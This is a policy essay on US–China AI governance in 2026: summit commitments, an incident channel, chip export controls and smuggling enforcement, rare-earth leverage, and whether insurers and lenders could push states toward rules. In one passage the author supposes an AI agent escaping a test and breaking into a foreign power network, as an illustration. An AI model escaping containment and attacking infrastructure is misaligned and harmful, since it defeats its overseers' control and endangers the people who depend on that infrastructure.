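Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On the morning of the September talks, Trump said of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and added that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

Two days later the White House published a list of the summit's results, *Fact Sheet* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", in which the countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese state news agency's report, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same two measures in nearly the same words. According to the White House, both leaders agreed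 to call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua and the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI".

China's foreign ministry said the Chinese and US armed forces would sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). None of this was a treaty, and *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

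The incident channel is the most concrete result. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick warning from Washington could prevent that, and Washington would have a strong reason to send one. The channel could therefore work without penalties to enforce it when both governments want to avoid a misunderstanding.

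The channel is much less useful against cheating, because each government decides what to report about itself. The published terms also contain very little detail. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November the governments still hadn't announced who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could risk war.

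A communication channel also only helps if the other side answers. After American forces shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### What they added in Shenzhen

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led much of the preparation, set out modest aims on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing testing methods might later help each country judge the other's test results, but it doesn't oblige either to test anything.

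After meeting Xi on November 19, Trump told NBC that they both thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails on AI. He acknowledged that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

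China's official account is vaguer. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), posted by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, reports that Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI is always under human control". It does not mention guardrails or military operations. China may well have agreed to both in private, but it has given Washington no public text to hold it to.

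| Commitment | What each side has to do | How the other would learn of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | Exchange views | A missed meeting would be obvious |
| Incident channel (September) | Send warnings about undefined "incidents" | Only through its own intelligence, if the other side stays silent |
| Minimum guardrails (November) | Undefined | Impossible to say without a rule |
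| Human involvement in military action (November) | Involve a human before a "major" operation | No method announced |

Neither government has announced who would judge a breach of these commitments or what the penalty would be. The military commitment comes closest to a real rule, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent first spoke of human involvement in "any" military decision and then of "major" actions. The narrower version could let a drone choose its own targets in an operation that a general had approved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the commitment would work.

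It would also be very hard to verify. From outside, a strike looks the same whether an officer considered it for an hour, an officer approved it in a second, or software launched it alone. A log could record the approval, but armies would be very unlikely to show such logs to a rival. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower and clearer, and probably easy to accept because neither country wanted to hand that decision to AI anyway. The same may be true of the 2026 version. Downs and colleagues would call this shallow cooperation.

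The rule wouldn't protect data centers either, since a human can order an attack on one.

### What each government says about global rules

The Trump administration accepts talks with China but rejects an international authority. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports these comments and adds that Washington has asked the G20 not to govern AI. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

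Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. If he is right, a shared limit would weaken the United States even if China obeyed it. As in Fearon's account of the early Cold War, a government that expects to pull further ahead has reason to put off a deal. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

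Beijing speaks much more warmly of global rules. In 2023 it said it would support discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. In September 2026 Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other" and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This support has required little of China so far. China would have more say in a UN institution than over rules written in Washington, and its proposals also stress respect for national sovereignty, which leaves it free to refuse intrusive inspections.

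Neither government offered at the summits to let outsiders inspect its data centers, and each would have reasons to refuse. American companies have the most valuable models, which a spy among the inspectors could steal. China may worry, as Britain did between the world wars, that inspectors would expose its weaknesses. Outsiders know little about China's data center capacity, and Beijing may prefer to keep Washington uncertain about it. Inspectors who reported only whether each side complied could reduce both risks, but the two governments would first have to agree on who the inspectors would be and how they would work.

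### A bargain without a judge

Great powers have accepted inspections, but mostly from each other. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. A joint commission discussed complaints but could not rule on them. In practice, a side that broke the treaty risked only that the other would stop complying too.

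The pandemic halted New START inspections in 2020. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States called this a violation and stopped sharing some of its own data in return. Both governments said they would still observe the treaty's main limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. For most of its life, it gave each side reliable information about the other's strategic nuclear forces without any court, board or Security Council vote. It also showed that a dispute over another issue can end inspections.

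A US–China agreement on AI could follow the same pattern. If China found that an American company had exceeded a limit on training, it could announce that it would exceed it too. The threat would be believable because China would want to catch up and nobody could veto its decision. However, the threat would deter cheating only if China could catch up fast enough. With far less compute, China might need much longer than the United States to match a forbidden training run, so the same right to withdraw would protect the United States more than it would protect China.

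The 2026 commitments also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump assured Xi the two countries would avoid trouble while both men led them. A later president could drop a summit understanding as easily as Trump dropped the Iran deal, which the Senate had never ratified. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the new working-level contacts looked like an attempt to make the relationship more durable. Officials who meet regularly could at least define an "incident" and agree on what each side must report. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

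## Can the states that control chips enforce rules on everyone else?

The United States already penalizes some conduct in AI by denying companies chips, without a treaty, inspectors or a United Nations vote. In November 2026 it extended this power to cover renting chips abroad as well as buying them. China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets.

### Where supply can be cut

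No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, TSMC prints them in Taiwan on Dutch machines, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. Several of these stages are chokepoints, meaning they are controlled by a few actors that can't easily be replaced.

| Stage | Who controls it | China's own alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | A few companies, mostly American | Adequate for older chips |
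| Most advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | A prototype that had made no working chips by late 2025 |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC, with older machines and higher costs |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Suppliers some years behind |

Washington claims authority over chips made in Taiwan because the factories use American technology. In 2020, it barred foreign factories from using that technology to make chips for Huawei, China's largest telecom equipment company, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Huawei's revenue fell by about 29% in 2021, though part of the drop came from the sale of one of its phone brands.

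The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained this kind of power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their best-known example is SWIFT, the Belgian messaging service that banks use for international payments. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

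Chips give the United States much more power to deny access than to monitor use. A bank sends a new message through SWIFT with every payment, but a chip normally sends no information to Washington after it leaves the factory. Much of recent American policy is meant to make up for this.

### Licenses to buy and licenses to rent

Exporters have needed a license to sell China the most advanced AI chips since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker models that fell outside the limits, and Washington then tightened the limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, has since loosened the policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let officials consider sales of chips such as the H200 case by case, rather than presume refusal as before.

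Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Malaysia.

The rule that took effect on November 19 narrows this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies when a data center that already has the chips later takes on such customers. Centers that were serving them before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027,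 to get a license.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In 100 days, at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that many H100s could do about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. Completing the forbidden training run of 10^26 operations in the same time would take almost 40 times as many chips.

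Splitting such a run across 40 data centers, each just under the limit, would not help much, because the rule counts linked data centers as one and unlinked ones can't easily train a model together. The threshold is strict but hard to enforce. Satellites have little chance of spotting 760 H100s, which draw less than a megawatt, so the US government has to rely on what operators know about their customers. American export law treats deliberately avoiding the facts as knowing them, but that is hard to prove when a Chinese company rents through a shell company.

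BIS now also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. It exempts customers headquartered in the United States, which favors American cloud companies over local ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Companies might reasonably wonder how eagerly BIS will enforce a rule that it says others wrote.

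The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on controlled chips and oblige exporters to report signs of diversion. This would give Washington some of the information it lacks about where chips are. It would not show who was using a chip that stayed in its approved location, so it would supplement the rental rule, not replace it. Nvidia has developed optional location software but opposes built-in controls that governments could use to disable chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chips contained such features. Requiring location checks may therefore lead China to keep the chips out.

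### A Gulf data center, from license to penalty

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centers. The United States would have some control over the best-known project, Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 is building it for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, with a planned capacity of 1 GW.

1. **License.** The UAE is among the countries for which chip exporters need a license. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or their equivalent.
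2. **Monitoring.** The department made this approval depend on security and reporting requirements but didn't publish them in detail. An earlier program gives an idea of what they might involve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*, a 2024 rule, offered faster exports to data centers that it had approved in advance. Applicants had to describe their customers and security, and accept visits by American officials.
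3. **Breach.** Suppose a Dubai company rents several hundred of the chips and turns out to belong to a Chinese group. That would exceed the November threshold, because a GB300 is several times as fast as an H100. The operator is best placed to notice, from its billing records and checks on who owns its customers.
4. **Penalty.** The department could fine the operator up to twice the value of a large transaction, or bar it from buying American technology. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison, if American prosecutors can reach them. Washington could also simply hold up the next shipment.

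Delay would probably hurt most, and an official could cause it just by answering slowly. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has about 100,000 chips and more than 200 MW of capacity, or about 2 kW per chip. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use about 7% of Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt, and the owners would need Washington's approval for the chips to use the rest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $178 million over its lifetime, and a one-year delay about $550 million.

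Countries that host data centers also have leverage over the states that control chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host governments may be able to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. If American developers depend on sites that take years to replace, the host can use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute. American officials couldn't seize chips in Abu Dhabi without Emirati help. The threat to withhold new chips is strongest while a site is still growing and weaker once Washington needs the site too.

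### Smuggling and the Nvidia affair

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) puts the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The median would be enough for almost five of the forbidden training runs in the earlier example.

Prosecutors have found only part of the smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Smugglers had relabeled some of them with the name of a made-up brand. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers. They alleged that the defendants had set up dummy machines to deceive auditors. If so, counting the machines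 in a data center wouldn't be enough to detect smuggling.

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, has exposed weaknesses at each stage of enforcement. Its assets grew about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records cited by the Associated Press (2026). In 2024, Commerce Department investigators began examining whether it was sending Nvidia chips to China, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department*.

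The Commerce Department can formally notify a supplier that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received such a notice about Megaspeed and stopped selling to the company voluntarily in June 2025. Gioino (2026) points out in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that investigators had asked for its sales records a month earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

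The matter became a scandal in the fall of 2026, when the press reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been in a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. China denies this. Huang resigned on November 12 and was back in charge by November 23. ABC News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers* (2026) reports that he returned after an unusual push from Trump. Trump said that Nvidia's board had done "what we wanted them to do", according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026).

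On December 1, Huang told two House committees that Nvidia had obeyed the law and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips. But according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China. The Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia’s chips have been improperly diverted* (2026) reports that two days later, at a Senate hearing, he again conceded that smuggling was likely.

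Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made or why it had stopped selling, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the Republican majority. PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026) reports that the committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

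Nobody has shown publicly how many chips Megaspeed diverted, if any, and no charges were public as of December 1. Megaspeed denied the allegation in 2025 and has now hired a law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. The need for a census suggests that nobody was tracking the chips closely. The supplier doing the checking also earned money from each sale, and the president intervened on behalf of its chief executive while Congress was investigating. Two years after the inquiry began, the only known penalty was one Nvidia chose to impose.

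### How much the controls have slowed China

The controls still have some effect despite leaks. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading American models because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. He said serving customers used up most of his team's computing power.

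These accounts are useful, but a developer short of chips has reason to blame Washington for its own weaknesses. The American lead in compute still supports the accounts, because it is much larger than the American lead in total data center capacity.

Chinese chips have improved, and Huawei's Ascend 910C approaches Nvidia's H100 in raw speed. But SMIC has to make such chips without ASML's best machines, and high-bandwidth memory is scarce. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to training on Nvidia's. Reuters reported that December that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an advanced lithography machine, and that the target for working chips was 2028, though 2030 was more realistic.

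The Chinese government wants to end its reliance on American chips, even when it can buy them. In 2025 it told data centers receiving state money to use Chinese chips, and in January 2026, after Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Chinese customs officials held up deliveries. Threats to withhold chips therefore have less force against China.

### A coalition of chip-controlling democracies

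If each supplier sets its own controls, buyers can look for the least strict one. The United States addressed part of this problem in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan joined it in restricting sales of chipmaking machines to China. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to go much further. They argue that no democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but that together democracies have the energy, capital, talent and industry to lead. They propose faster approval of each other's investments, joint work on critical minerals and AI safety, and common standards for transparency and incident reporting.

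The authors also think that a race led by authoritarian governments would carry a greater risk of catastrophe, because those governments are more likely to hide failures. The authors' coalition could act like a global regulator toward outsiders, although it would not be one. For example, if its members gave access to chips only to countries that reported incidents, any country that wanted to build a large data center would have a reason to comply.

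Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on the AI supply chain, comes closest to such a coalition. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed its declaration in December 2025. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India in February. It is a coalition of useful suppliers and investors rather than of democracies. Its declaration contains no binding obligations or penalties.

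Commercial incentives help explain why the coalition includes Gulf states. Phillips-Robins and colleagues rank the UAE first among ten countries as a place to build a data center, provided war doesn't interfere. A project there takes about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. A coalition limited to democracies would exclude the UAE, the fastest builder, which could then turn to China.

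Members also have to accept rules they didn't write. Singapore signed the declaration, and eleven months later Washington put it on the list of countries that need licenses because of diversion. Washington has repeatedly changed its policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, based partly on how far it trusted each country. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, but it didn't formally withdraw most of it until November 2026. A government deciding where to buy chips for the next decade has reason to want an alternative supplier.

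A larger problem is that the controls don't restrain the United States, which runs them. Most of the world's AI compute is there, and using it requires no export license. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory withhold chipmaking machines or chips from American companies that trained dangerous models, but Taiwan depends on Washington for its defense, and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines, depends on American parts. The coalition could therefore enforce an American rule on Malaysia much more easily than it could enforce a shared rule on the United States.

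Withholding chips gives China a reason to follow a rule only if China can get the chips by complying. The United States withholds its best chips from China to preserve a lead, and it would presumably continue to do so even if China observed every safety standard. To use chips to enforce a shared rule, Washington would have to promise to supply them in return for compliance, which would mean giving up part of the lead the controls were meant to protect.

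### China's rare earths and the trade truce

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and makes an even larger share of the strongest permanent magnets. The magnets go into electric motors, weapons, hard drives and chipmaking machines. Other countries have rare earth ores but few refineries or magnet factories.

In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Magnet exports fell by about three quarters within two months, and some car factories in the United States and Europe had to stop production. Washington responded in May by restricting sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to release more rare earths.

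The next round began on September 29, when the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it. On October 9 China announced controls on five more rare earths and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Sales for making advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval. China had copied the American legal method of controlling foreign products through a small but essential ingredient.

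Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, and on October 30 he and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended its October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule for the same period and cut some tariffs. China kept its April licensing system, so it could still slow deliveries.

A year later, the two governments were still observing a truce of sorts. Before the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, American officials said the talks would focus on carrying out the trade agreement (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). But Washington introduced its rule on overseas data centers the day Trump and Xi met. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test the relationship (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

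### A shared rule or only a pause?

The truce is a limited self-enforcing agreement. Each government refrains from some restrictions because it expects the other to retaliate with its own. They don't need inspectors, because importers notice within days when deliveries stop, and they don't need an outside body to authorize a response. Reciprocity works much the same way in Fearon's example of spy satellites.

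However, the truce regulates only the use of the chokepoints. It doesn't limit what either country trains or protect anyone's data centers. The two governments could in principle extend it, so that China would lose access to chips if it exceeded a training limit and the United States would lose access to magnets if it exceeded one. This would fix the main weakness of an agreement based only on the right to withdraw, because China could punish the United States without first catching up in AI. But importers can't detect a secret training run, so the governments would still need verification.

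The two penalties also take effect at different speeds. Many manufacturers hold only a few weeks' or months' supply of magnets, so China can cause harm quickly. A ban on chip sales mainly slows future growth because installed chips keep running, so a country that broke the limit could finish its training run before it felt the loss. In the repeated game, that delay makes cheating more attractive to China than to the United States.

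Both penalties will weaken as each side finds substitutes, and a state facing a weaker penalty has to care more about the future to keep the rule. China is already funding its own chip industry, and in July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to take a stake in MP Materials, the main American producer of rare earths, and to guarantee it a minimum price.

Continued supply could slow this process, because a Chinese company that can count on Nvidia chips has less reason to struggle with Huawei's. But both governments learned from Busan how dangerous dependence is, and neither can be sure that the other will keep selling after the next election or quarrel. So far they have used the truce to build alternatives, so it is more of a pause than the start of a shared rule.

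If China can make competitive chips by about 2030, the United States' ability to trade chips for compliance is probably near its peak now. This gives the United States a reason to bargain early and China a reason to wait.

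## Could companies, insurers and lenders enforce rules out of commercial need?

The owner of a bombed data center loses money whether or not the attack was lawful. Owners, insurers and lenders therefore have reason to want stable rules even when their governments would rather keep a free hand. The argument from market necessity holds that this commercial pressure could produce rules between states that don't trust each other:

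1. Companies put enormous sums into data centers that a drone strike or a new export ban could make worthless.
2. Insurers and lenders refuse to carry the risk, or charge heavily for it.
3. Facing higher costs, companies ask governments for predictable rules.
4. Governments agree because they want the investment.

Allianz Commercial's *The data center construction boom* projects that yearly investment will rise from around $500 billion in 2024 to more than $1 trillion as early as 2027. The rest of the argument is less certain because it depends on how insurers, lenders, companies and governments behave after an attack.

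### Insurers before and after the attacks

Data center owners usually insure against physical damage and the income lost while a site is out of service. Ordinary property policies exclude war, so protection against a drone strike by a state generally requires separate cover. According to Middle East Insurance Review, lenders want cover for the full cost of construction, even though a plausible disaster would destroy much less, and insurers can supply only a fraction of that cover at competitive rates. InsuranceERM's *Data centre insurance capacity hits $15bn but fresh cedant approach needed* puts capacity at $15 billion, less than half the estimated cost of Colossus 2.

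Three weeks before the war with Iran began, the broker Lockton described the data center insurance market as still "buyer-friendly" because so many insurers had entered it (Jimenez-Sanchez 2026, *Data centre risks shift as market develops*). By September, skeptical insurers had become a new obstacle for developers, according to *Data centers have an insurance problem* (McDonnell 2026). *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, the law firm McGuireWoods' advice to data center operators, also describes a hardening market, in which insurers typically raise prices and narrow what they cover.

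The timing fits the argument, but besides war, insurers also worry about storms, a risk that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not reduce. Benyon, writing in a reinsurance trade magazine, cites a finding by the insurer MS Amlin that 51% of planned American data center projects, worth some $670 billion, are in states exposed to severe storms. In Rosanes (2026), *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*, the broker Howden reports that 20 American locations account for around 80% of the data center floor space that tornadoes and hail hit over ten years.

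Insurers are also still covering data centers. The broker Aon has expanded its data center program to $5 billion of cover, including some for terrorism. Illien, Doenecke and Naik (2026) report in *Zurich Sees Data Center Boom Spurring Insurance Securitization* that insurers may soon need to pass some of the risk to investors by selling securities. Middle East Insurance Review reports a forecast that yearly data center premiums will reach $24.2 billion by 2030, up from $10.6 billion, so insurers have good reason to find ways to stay.

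If private insurers withdrew, a government could take over the risk instead of negotiating a rule. Shipping provides a precedent. With war premiums in the Strait of Hormuz near record highs, three large insurers backed a $40 billion US reinsurance facility, which insures insurers, according to Recamara (2026) in *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles*.

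### Whom an insurer can punish

Insurers have almost no power over an attacker. When Iran struck Amazon's data centers, insurers could not penalize it by canceling coverage, because Iran did not hold the insurance on them. When insurers raise premiums after a strike, data center owners pay the increase, including owners who broke no rule.

Insurance disputes can still produce a judgment about who was responsible. McGuireWoods warns that some insurers may refuse to pay for a cyberattack by alleging, even without proof, that a state was behind it. A court might have to decide whether the policy's exclusion applies, but its ruling would settle only whether the owner or the insurer bore the loss.

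Insurers have more influence over the companies they cover. Suppose a strike on a $10 billion data center would destroy half its value, and the yearly chance of a strike is 0.1% if the site has only civilian customers and 1% if an army rents servers there. The expected loss is then $5 million a year without the army and $50 million with it. If the insurer added the $45 million difference to the yearly premium, the owner would turn away an army whose contract earned less than that. This would encourage owners to keep military and civilian computing apart, which lawyers already recommend.

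This works only if the insurer knows who a site's customers are and attackers spare sites with no military customers. The Iranian outlet that published 29 targets in March chose American companies. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, which is being built near an air base that hosts American troops. If attackers choose sites because of the owner's nationality or a nearby base, turning away military customers lowers the risk much less.

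### What lenders can demand

*Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Wee, 2026) describes a common way to pay for a data center. A separate company borrows the money and owns the site, a large technology company leases the site, and the rent repays the debt. One such owner, Beignet Investor, issued $27.3 billion of debt for a Meta campus in Louisiana.

Lenders could make a loan conditional on the owner keeping up its insurance, excluding military tenants or accepting outside audits, and could demand early repayment if it failed to comply. The Beignet debt, for example, runs until 2049, so a condition attached to it might outlast several governments. American chip policy, by contrast, has changed direction several times in two years.

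Demanding repayment could hurt the lender too, because if the owner couldn't pay, the lender would be left with a building full of chips that lose value quickly. Wee cites a Bank of England warning that data centers unable to support newer chips may become outdated sooner than expected. When the American operator Cyxtera entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2023, some of its lenders committed up to $200 million to keep it running. Lenders therefore have the most power before they hand over the money, and they are least likely to enforce a condition if breaking it doesn't threaten repayment.

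Companies that can pay from their own income don't need to accept financing conditions. That may be changing, as some of the biggest American spenders are turning to lenders and investors. But a lender mainly wants its money back, so it would have little reason to forbid a secret training run that made the borrower richer.

### Concrete before rules

After the attacks, companies and their hosts mostly spread out and reinforced their buildings. Amazon began advising customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions once the first group of data centers there had been damaged. In September it said the destruction "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to Dalatey (2026), in *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored*. (An AZ, or availability zone, is a group of data centers meant to keep working when another group fails.)

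The United Arab Emirates is redesigning the 5 GW campus of which Stargate UAE is the first part. Sources told Reuters that the country would probably replace the single campus with a network of sites (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and defenses against drones and missiles. Reuters couldn't determine how this would affect costs or the schedule. The $30 billion first phase is expected to continue with some modifications, and its first 200 MW was due to start operating in 2026. G42, which leads the project, says work is progressing as planned.

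Owners can strengthen a data center's walls without anyone's permission, but a rule against attacks needs the likely attacker's cooperation. Insurers can also assess the protection a wall offers more easily than the protection a treaty offers. Benyon cites an analysis by the risk modeling firm Synthetik, which finds that damage usually stays local if a blast remains outside a data center but can spread through much of the building if it gets in. Stronger walls therefore reduce the expected loss whether or not Iran signs an agreement.

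The redesign may still help the law of war work. Officials are considering putting the most sensitive data, including military data, inside mountains. That would separate some of the army's computing from civilian sites, although the aim is to protect the data rather than to comply with the law.

The Gulf governments have the clearest commercial reason to want a rule, because they had long advertised their countries as safe places to invest, but they didn't launch the strikes. The argument from market necessity is strongest when the government that loses business is also the one that has to change its behavior.

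### The White House commitment

In September 2026 the largest American developers promised to follow some rules, but these concerned the safety of AI models, not attacks on data centers. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes four voluntary steps the companies agreed to take, including introducing internal controls, working with an independent auditor to assess them, and setting up a board committee to review the findings.

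Trump called the accord between the White House and major AI developers "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no enforcement mechanism was announced. The accord's text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" later. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle AI's growth.

The deadlines came in December, after the companies met Trump's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

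| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline. Each company hires its own auditor, and its board reviews the results. An outsider may therefore detect a broken promise, but nobody outside the company has a stated duty to punish it.

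AI companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model, was only 17%. The scores are based on what companies disclosed, so some companies may have done more than their scores show.

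In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues instead that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the danger.

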